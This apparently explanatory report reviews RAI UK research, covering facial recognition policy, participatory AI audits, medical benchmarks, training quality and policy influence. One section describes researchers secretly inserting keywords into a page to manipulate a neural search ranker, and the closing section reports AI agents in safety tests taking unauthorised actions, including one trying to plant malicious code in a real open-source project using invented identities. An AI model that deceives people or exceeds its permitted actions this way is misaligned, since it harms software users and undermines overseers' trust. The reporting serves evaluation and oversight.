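- whether the technology discriminates by race, and how effective it is
- whether the police have tested it well enough
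- whether the police reuse the same large watchlist in different places
- whether watchlists should include people with no connection to the area
- whether officers follow the policy in practice

The police rely on a 2023 study by the National Physical Laboratory, which found no statistically significant differences between races or genders at a threshold of 0.6, though lower thresholds introduced racial bias. Oswald and colleagues reply that smaller differences can still be unfair and that test conditions differ from those on the street. A difference that isn't statistically significant may also be chance, so settling the matter requires a larger test in real conditions. The police make this harder by deleting each watchlist after an operation, which prevents outsiders from checking how the police compiled it or whom the cameras missed. The team's objection to this deletion is its strongest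 point, because it applies whether or not the software is biased.

Its evidence on effectiveness is weaker. The Equality and Human Rights Commission told the court that positive identifications averaged 0.06% of the watchlist. On lists of 10,000 to 17,000 names, that is roughly six to ten people per operation. But most people on a list will never walk past the camera, so a longer list can lower the percentage without making the operation less useful. Arrests per hour of police time would be a better measure, and the team does ask whether the same resources would have achieved more elsewhere.

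Oswald and colleagues conclude that England and Wales need an independent regulator able to intervene in operations as well as review policies. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) also thinks the narrow challenge left significant questions open. Starkey (2026) reported on the day of the judgment, in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, that an appeal would follow.

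### PHAWM

Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow leads PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies), which aims to let patients, nurses, curators and web users decide what counts as a fault in an AI system. Experts usually make that decision because they usually carry out the audits. The team has 25 researchers from seven universities, along with 23 partner organisations, according to the University of Glasgow's *UofG lends support to UK projects* (2024).

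The Digital Humanities Institute's *Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies* lists an "independent advisory committee" led by Gina Neff. Neff is also RAI UK's deputy chief executive, so the committee is not independent of the funder.

PHAWM argues that the public should be involved because fairness has no single definition. One of its test systems, SPARRA, covers about 80% of people in Scotland and estimates each month how likely each of them is to need emergency hospital care within a year. A health manager might want it to be equally accurate for every group, while a patient might care more about whether it misses sick people like them. A developer who chooses the fairness measure can pick the one that makes the system look best, which the project calls "fairwashing".

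Experts have already found bias in SPARRA, but its detailed data isn't public, so it is hard for anyone else to audit. RAI UK's *PHAWM* describes other test cases in search engines, hate speech detection, museum and library collections, and Wikipedia articles in languages with few editors. The project has run health workshops with 17 participants and cultural heritage workshops with 96 professionals. By October 2025, it had released a workbench, a set of software tools for auditing.

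Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) describe one kind of audit in detail in *All Eyes on the Ranker*. In November and December 2025 they ran three workshops of two and a half hours with 21 people and paid each person £40. The participants first audited TikTok together, using a section of the EU's Digital Services Act, to learn what an audit involves. They then wrote down what mattered to them in search results. Relevance, lack of bias, accuracy and control came up most often, and these became the standards for the audit.

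Participants next tried a search engine that the researchers had built on a copy of Wikipedia. For the query "famous doctor", a ranking method that only matches keywords scored 0.09 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant results come first. A neural method, which uses a language model to judge meaning, scored 1, but participants noticed that its results were mostly men and mostly European. After each search, they marked on a diagram of the system whether they thought the problems came from the documents, the ranking or the display.

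At the end, the groups listed the effects that search engines can have on society and linked these effects to their original standards. For example, they connected a lack of diversity in results with stereotypes and political polarisation. The researchers turned the notes and recordings into a list of harms under four headings: what people come to believe, whom the results represent, how the system works, and wider social effects.

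The most important result came when the researchers secretly added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of a biography of Helen Keaney. This exploited a weakness in the neural method and raised the page from 17th place into the top five for "Tylenol", a painkiller brand. Participants at first accepted the results as genuine, and became suspicious only after the facilitators had urged them several times to look more closely.

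This result is awkward for a project that aims to have the public catch what experts miss, and Rezk and colleagues deserve credit for reporting it. They attribute the failure to the trust participants had built up in the neural method during earlier tasks. The design can't confirm this, because every group saw the weak method first and none looked for the manipulated page without that experience. The manipulation was also quite subtle, since the biography was already somewhat related to the query before anyone changed it.

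The participants were not typical of the public either. The researchers recruited them through a university campus, and 17 of the 21 were under 35. No company was required to respond to the audit, either. Participants wanted a way to report and correct bad results, and one compared the available filters to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". PHAWM plans a certification framework, which might give audits more force, but only if developers or regulators agree to act on the findings.

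### AdSoLve

Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London leads AdSoLve (Addressing Socio-technical Limitations of LLMs for Medical and Social Computing), which combines computer science with law, ethics and healthcare. The project starts from the difference between passing an exam and doing a job. RAI UK's *AdSoLve* notes that GPT-4, a 2023 model, did very well on questions from the US medical licensing exam. But choosing the right answer from a list is very different from diagnosing a patient or monitoring them for months.

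The team is therefore building a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models, based on actual work in medicine and law. It first reviews laws and ethical guidance to decide what safe use requires, such as privacy, factual accuracy and awareness of context. Clinicians, lawyers and other users then help turn these requirements into tasks and scoring methods. The team will reuse parts of existing benchmarks where they fit and write new tests where needed, for instance on privacy. It is also developing methods to fix the weaknesses it finds.

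The three main uses are diagnosis and monitoring in cancer and mental health, support for people managing their mental health, and legal work such as summarising long cases. All three depend on putting events in the right order, which the team considers a weakness of language models.

An ordinary accuracy test could miss errors in the order of events. Suppose a therapy patient had a panic attack, then started a drug, then slept better. A summary that puts the drug before the panic attack still mentions all three events, so it scores 3 out of 3 for content, but only two of the three pairs of events (67%) are in the right order. The mistake makes the drug look like a possible cause of the attack instead of a response to it.

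Scoring real summaries is harder, because experts may disagree about what a good one contains. Calder and colleagues found the same difficulty with police tools, so if AdSoLve finds a convincing solution, it would also help PROBabLE Futures. At AdSoLve's launch in December 2024, the team presented a platform for evaluating models and discussed its requirements with people from NHS England, Microsoft and the legal technology sector.

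RAI UK lists more than 20 papers under AdSoLve. Several relate closely to the project's aims, including a review of how researchers evaluate language models in legal work and a study of how models summarise timelines from social media. Others are about realistic images of hand gestures, or materials that use light to drive chemical reactions. Large grants that support several research groups often produce such a mix, so the number of papers is a poor measure of progress on the benchmark. Better evidence of progress would be a hospital or law firm using the tests to reject a system that had passed its exams.

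Two figures that RAI UK gives for the NHS show why such tests are needed. According to the 2025 annual report, a toolkit piloted in three NHS trusts cut identified demographic bias by 15% and raised clinicians' confidence by 20%. Neither figure is usable as evidence without a baseline, a sample size and a method. A fall in *identified* bias could mean that there was less bias or that staff found less of it. Greater confidence is an improvement only if it is justified. Lawal's team found that trust can stop police from checking AI, and PHAWM's participants trusted a search engine that the researchers had rigged.

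## Skills work and engagement with policymakers

Training is one obvious remedy for misplaced trust in AI, and RAI UK's skills pillar began by checking how good the existing training was.

### The review of training materials

*A UK perspective on responsible education for responsible AI* (Klyshbekova, Reyes Cruz and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for UK training in responsible AI. Between March and July 2024, two researchers searched Google using 17 words related to "responsible" (including "fair" and "feminist"), 21 related to AI and 13 related to training, which allows 4,641 combinations. They found 280 resources, and 211 remained after they removed duplicates, dead links, material from outside the UK and anything that was not training or ignored AI's social side.

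Universities and colleges provided 55% of the 211 resources, and about half of the 211 required payment. The team could not access paid courses or degree programmes, so it excluded them. After a few more exclusions, it had 47 free resources to assess in depth.

The 21 reviewers, 18 from academia and three from civil society, worked in fields ranging from computer vision to dental education. According to RAI UK's 2025 annual report, the group included people from 13 universities. They began with four resources, from Microsoft, the software company Dataiku, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. In later workshops they turned their complaints into questions, such as what the provider stands to gain, then divided the free resources among themselves and applied the questions to each.

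Only 17% of the 47 resources defined responsible AI, and 28% clearly dealt with a particular context, such as a hospital or an industry. About a third (34%) stated what learners should know or be able to do by the end. The reviewers thought 43% served a private interest, and they could not tell who had made 23% of the resources or how qualified those people were. They rated 29 resources low for active, learner-centred teaching and only one high, a two-hour practical on fairness in machine learning. One reviewer dismissed Dataiku's guide as "just marketing material", and another pointed out that its list of risks covered only the firm's customers.

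These percentages rest on personal judgement, and because the reviewers split the resources between them, many resources probably had only one reviewer. Most reviewers also had a conflict of interest because they worked for universities, which often charge for their own courses and compete with the companies whose free courses the reviewers were marking down. The review shows that much of the free training is poor, but it cannot show that paid university courses are any better.

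RAI UK summarised the findings as "four markers" of good training, but the list varies between versions. In *Four things to look for when choosing your next Responsible AI training* (February 2025), Abbott, Aicardi and colleagues told learners to check for context, private interests, sound teaching methods and undisclosed AI-generated content. The annual report leaves out AI-generated content and lists relevance to a context, trusted developers, a clear audience and material that prompts discussion. RAI UK's *Landscape Analysis of Responsible AI Educational Resources* has a third list, which adds a definition of responsible AI that covers society as well as technology, and the journal article has five points.

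Most of these differences are minor, but the one about providers matters. Abbott and colleagues warned that a company invested in language models might not teach people when to avoid using them, and the journal article also tells learners to question providers' interests. The annual report instead advises looking for developers with qualifications and credibility. Microsoft would easily meet that standard, but one reviewer could not tell whether its course was training or a sales pitch.

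### Six skills projects

In September 2024 RAI UK gave six teams 12 months to make their own training materials. Abbott and colleagues published their advice five months later, so its markers can have had little effect on the teams' original plans.

Judy Robertson of the University of Edinburgh led the project with the widest distribution. Her team worked with six teachers of different subjects to write lesson materials for five of those subjects, along with resources for pupils who need extra support. It trained about 200 teachers and built a website where teachers can review AI tools and classroom activities for each other. The team also wrote the *Teach AI Literacy Handbook*, which includes a draft AI curriculum for Scotland, and posted a copy to every secondary school in the country in August 2025. The Scottish Government, Education Scotland and the Scottish Qualifications Authority supported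 the curriculum work, which gives it a better chance of lasting than most one-year projects.

Pupils had a larger role in a second Scottish project. According to *Improving AI skills in schools and communities*, Konstantina Martzoukou of Robert Gordon University led the work, and secondary pupils turned their own experiences of generative AI into cartoons with fictional characters. The cartoons became part of a free toolkit on privacy, academic honesty and judging information. The team also wanted school librarians to play a bigger part in teaching these subjects. RAI UK has since funded a follow-up project to build a network of instructors.

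The legal project produced eight free online courses on generative AI in legal work, according to RAI UK's *Skills Projects*. The other three teams made an A-to-Z picture book for primary schools, classroom activities on computer vision and generative art, and activities to help young refugees deal with AI-generated misinformation.

RAI UK says that collaborative, subject-specific teaching "underpins meaningful learning gains" but gives no data on gains from any of the six projects. Its figures are about reach, but some of the handbooks sent to every school will still be in the school office, and a person who opens an online course may leave after a minute. Robertson's team collected feedback from teachers who tried the materials in class, which helps to improve the materials but doesn't measure what pupils learned.

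The Scottish mailing was a missed chance to find out whether AI literacy materials work. The team could have sent the handbook to half the schools in August and the rest a term later, and given pupils in both groups the same short test in between. The schools that had to wait would have lost very little, and Scotland would have had some of the best evidence anywhere on the question.

### NHS champions and the AI+Us Alliance

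RAI UK also trains people through networks. Its Responsible AI NHS Champions are health service staff who receive training and support, help colleagues spot the risks and uses of AI, and report what they see on the wards to national policymakers. King's Health Partners (2026), which leads RAI UK's health and social care working group, describes the network as growing and multidisciplinary, but the working group's chair, its national specialty adviser and the champions' coordinator are all urological surgeons, one still in training and one retired.

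The network fills a gap, because NHS organisations often make decisions about AI on their own. A useful measure of its success would be how often a champion's warning led a hospital to change or drop a tool. The working group has also held a policy roundtable on trust in NHS AI, with new polling of the public. King's Health Partners says the results challenge common assumptions about what patients think, but doesn't give the results.

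The AI+Us Alliance is meant to take the skills materials around the country. RAI UK's *AI+Us Alliance* promises events in schools and community halls for pupils, teachers and policymakers. The first three took place between January and March 2026 at the universities of Nottingham, Glasgow and Southampton, all founding members of RAI UK. Nottingham's was a free family day open to the public. Glasgow's audience was mostly university students, and Southampton's event was for its own students. Students could benefit too, but they are among the easiest people for a university to reach.

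In August 2026 RAI UK published its lessons from the alliance in "Why You Can't Learn to Question AI Alone". According to the post, the skills work began with a question about adoption, so the emphasis has moved towards questioning the technology. The main lesson agrees with the training review, in which one reviewer complained that online courses without group discussion lose the chance to reflect and learn from mistakes. However, group discussion is harder to scale because it needs rooms and facilitators, while a website can serve any number of people at little extra cost. RAI UK's funding also ends in March 2028.

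### Consultations and white papers

RAI UK reports that 75% of its policy activities in 2024–25 concerned UK national policymaking. The rest included work with bodies such as the United Nations and the World Health Organization. The programme most regularly engages policymakers by responding to official consultations, but it also runs workshops and conferences, publishes white papers and gives evidence to Parliament.

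RAI UK's *Reports* lists 15 responses to policymakers, seven of them from PROBabLE Futures. That team has written to the Ministry of Justice about evidence generated by software, to the European Commission about high-risk AI, and to official reviews of sentencing and the criminal courts. Another response, to the UN's human rights office, drew on workshops with 59 people in 19 countries about how image generators portray different cultures.

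When RAI UK responds to a consultation as a whole programme, it has to represent many people. Thirteen researchers, including Ramchurn, Neff and Oswald, signed its response on copyright and AI. Early-career researchers coordinate consultation responses, including this one, as part of their training.

RAI UK invited the investigators on all its funded projects to contribute to its response on the AI Growth Lab, the government's proposed regulatory sandbox for the whole economy. In a regulatory sandbox, companies can test products under adjusted rules while regulators watch. Ramchurn, Neff and colleagues (2026) combined the replies into the 14-page *Responsible AI UK response to the DSIT's call for evidence*. They welcomed the proposal because a sandbox can help to deal with regulatory barriers and teach regulators about new technology. But they made their support conditional on proper design,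 with attention to the risks and benefits for the whole of society. This condition is sensible, if cautious, and few people would dispute it.

The white papers take clearer positions. The first, from July 2025, has co-authors from India, Indonesia, Africa and South America. They argued that poorer countries should not simply copy AI rules from rich ones, because those rules do not address their needs, and that concentrating AI development in a few places worsens existing inequalities. RAI UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Responsible AI* (2025), the second paper, examines how organisations use responsible AI toolkits and where the toolkits fall short. Some of the toolkits came from RAI UK's own projects, so an outside review would carry more weight. The third, written with a European partner, compares lessons from British and European research on trustworthy AI.

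### The human rights inquiry

Parliament's inquiry into human rights and AI is a good test of whether this work influences policy. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, opened it in July 2025. RAI UK and PROBabLE Futures each sent written evidence, and Sarah Kiden, who co-wrote RAI UK's submission, answered the committee's questions on 29 October.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. It wanted to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to risk, with strong penalties. It also objected that large developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though these organisations are often smaller and less able to spot problems. The committee argued that responsibility should lie with whoever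 is best placed to prevent the harm.

The committee was worried about facial recognition in public places and the profiling of prisoners, both of which fall within the field of RAI UK's PROBabLE Futures project. Four months earlier, Oswald and her colleagues had called for an independent regulator of police facial recognition, whereas the committee's proposed regulator would cover AI in general.

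A match of this kind is weak evidence of influence. The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions, and campaigners had been asking for tighter rules on facial recognition for years. The committee could easily have reached the same conclusions without RAI UK's submission. A recommendation in the committee's report that only RAI UK had made in its submission would be much better evidence.

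RAI UK's closest link to the committee may have been Karen Yeung, who led its AI Equality by Design project and was the inquiry's special adviser. An adviser usually has more opportunity to shape a report than a witness who appears once. But Yeung was already a professor of law, ethics and informatics at Birmingham, which was reason enough for the committee to choose her. RAI UK can fairly say that it funds people Parliament trusts, but it would be a stretch to credit the programme with her advice.

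The committee can only make recommendations, and the government had two months to reply. A new prime minister took office in the summer of 2026, after the inquiry began, and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade replaced the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had received several of RAI UK's responses. Kanishka Narayan, who had been the minister responsible for AI opportunities in the old department, became Minister for AI and now attends Cabinet. That continuity should help RAI UK, although officials who knew its work may have moved.

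### Risks from advanced AI

RAI UK's view of the most advanced AI is less clear. In June 2023, Ramchurn said that AI "won't threaten humanity". That November, the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments discussed the dangers of the most capable models. RAI UK took part in the AI Fringe, a set of events held alongside the summit, and collected academics' views for a joint paper on it.

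The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *How are Responsible AI UK connecting the AI ecosystem* (2023) set out the programme's position after the summit. It quoted the governments' declaration approvingly and put cooperation "at the heart of safe AI development". This was friendlier to the safety agenda than Ramchurn's remark had suggested, though people can cooperate on safety while disagreeing about the main danger.

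Ramchurn later served as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. About 100 experts worked under Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, to summarise what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI and how to manage them. Ramchurn's main subject was AI and sustainability, so the role is little evidence of whether he had changed his mind on threats to humanity. In December 2025 RAI UK published Karanam's post on its website, playing down such fears among AI researchers.

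By September 2026, RAI UK's leaders saw access to the most capable models as a pressing issue. In a post on the programme's website, Aled Lloyd Owen, with contributions from Ramchurn, Neff and Wendy Hall, responded to the American company Anthropic's refusal to let the UK's AI Security Institute test a new model. The institute is a government body that examines advanced AI for dangerous abilities. According to the post's title, the refusal "heralds the end of the road for mutual collaboration on frontier AI assessment".

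TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Anthropic released the model to approved partners on 1 September and, according to the *Financial Times*, gave comparable American organisations access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. The institute's tests had proved useful in April, when they showed that an earlier Mythos model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, in three of ten attempts.

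Anthropic had given no public reason for the decision when TNW reported it, so any explanation has to be inferred from the background. In August, the company acknowledged a serious incident during the institute's tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. One AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

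The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the companies' cyber safeguards. Anthropic blamed both weak security controls and the models' behaviour, and paused some external cyber tests while it tightened its own procedures. A company might reasonably hesitate to hand over its next model after that, but this does not explain why American testers received it. Politics may be part of the reason. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* links to an account of Anthropic offering the US government more early access to end a dispute over export controls.

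RAI UK's warning seemed to be borne out on 25 September, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute. This would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Even so, "the end of the road" is a strong phrase, because companies make these decisions one model at a time and can reverse them with the next.

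The post's underlying concern is still valid, because a company that can choose whether to share each model can refuse again. It is also compatible with what Ramchurn said in 2023, since people can want an independent check on a model that can break into computer networks without expecting human extinction. But his advice that "we don't need to fear artificial intelligence" is less convincing now, because an agent that invents people to get malicious code into real software is a good reason for some fear.
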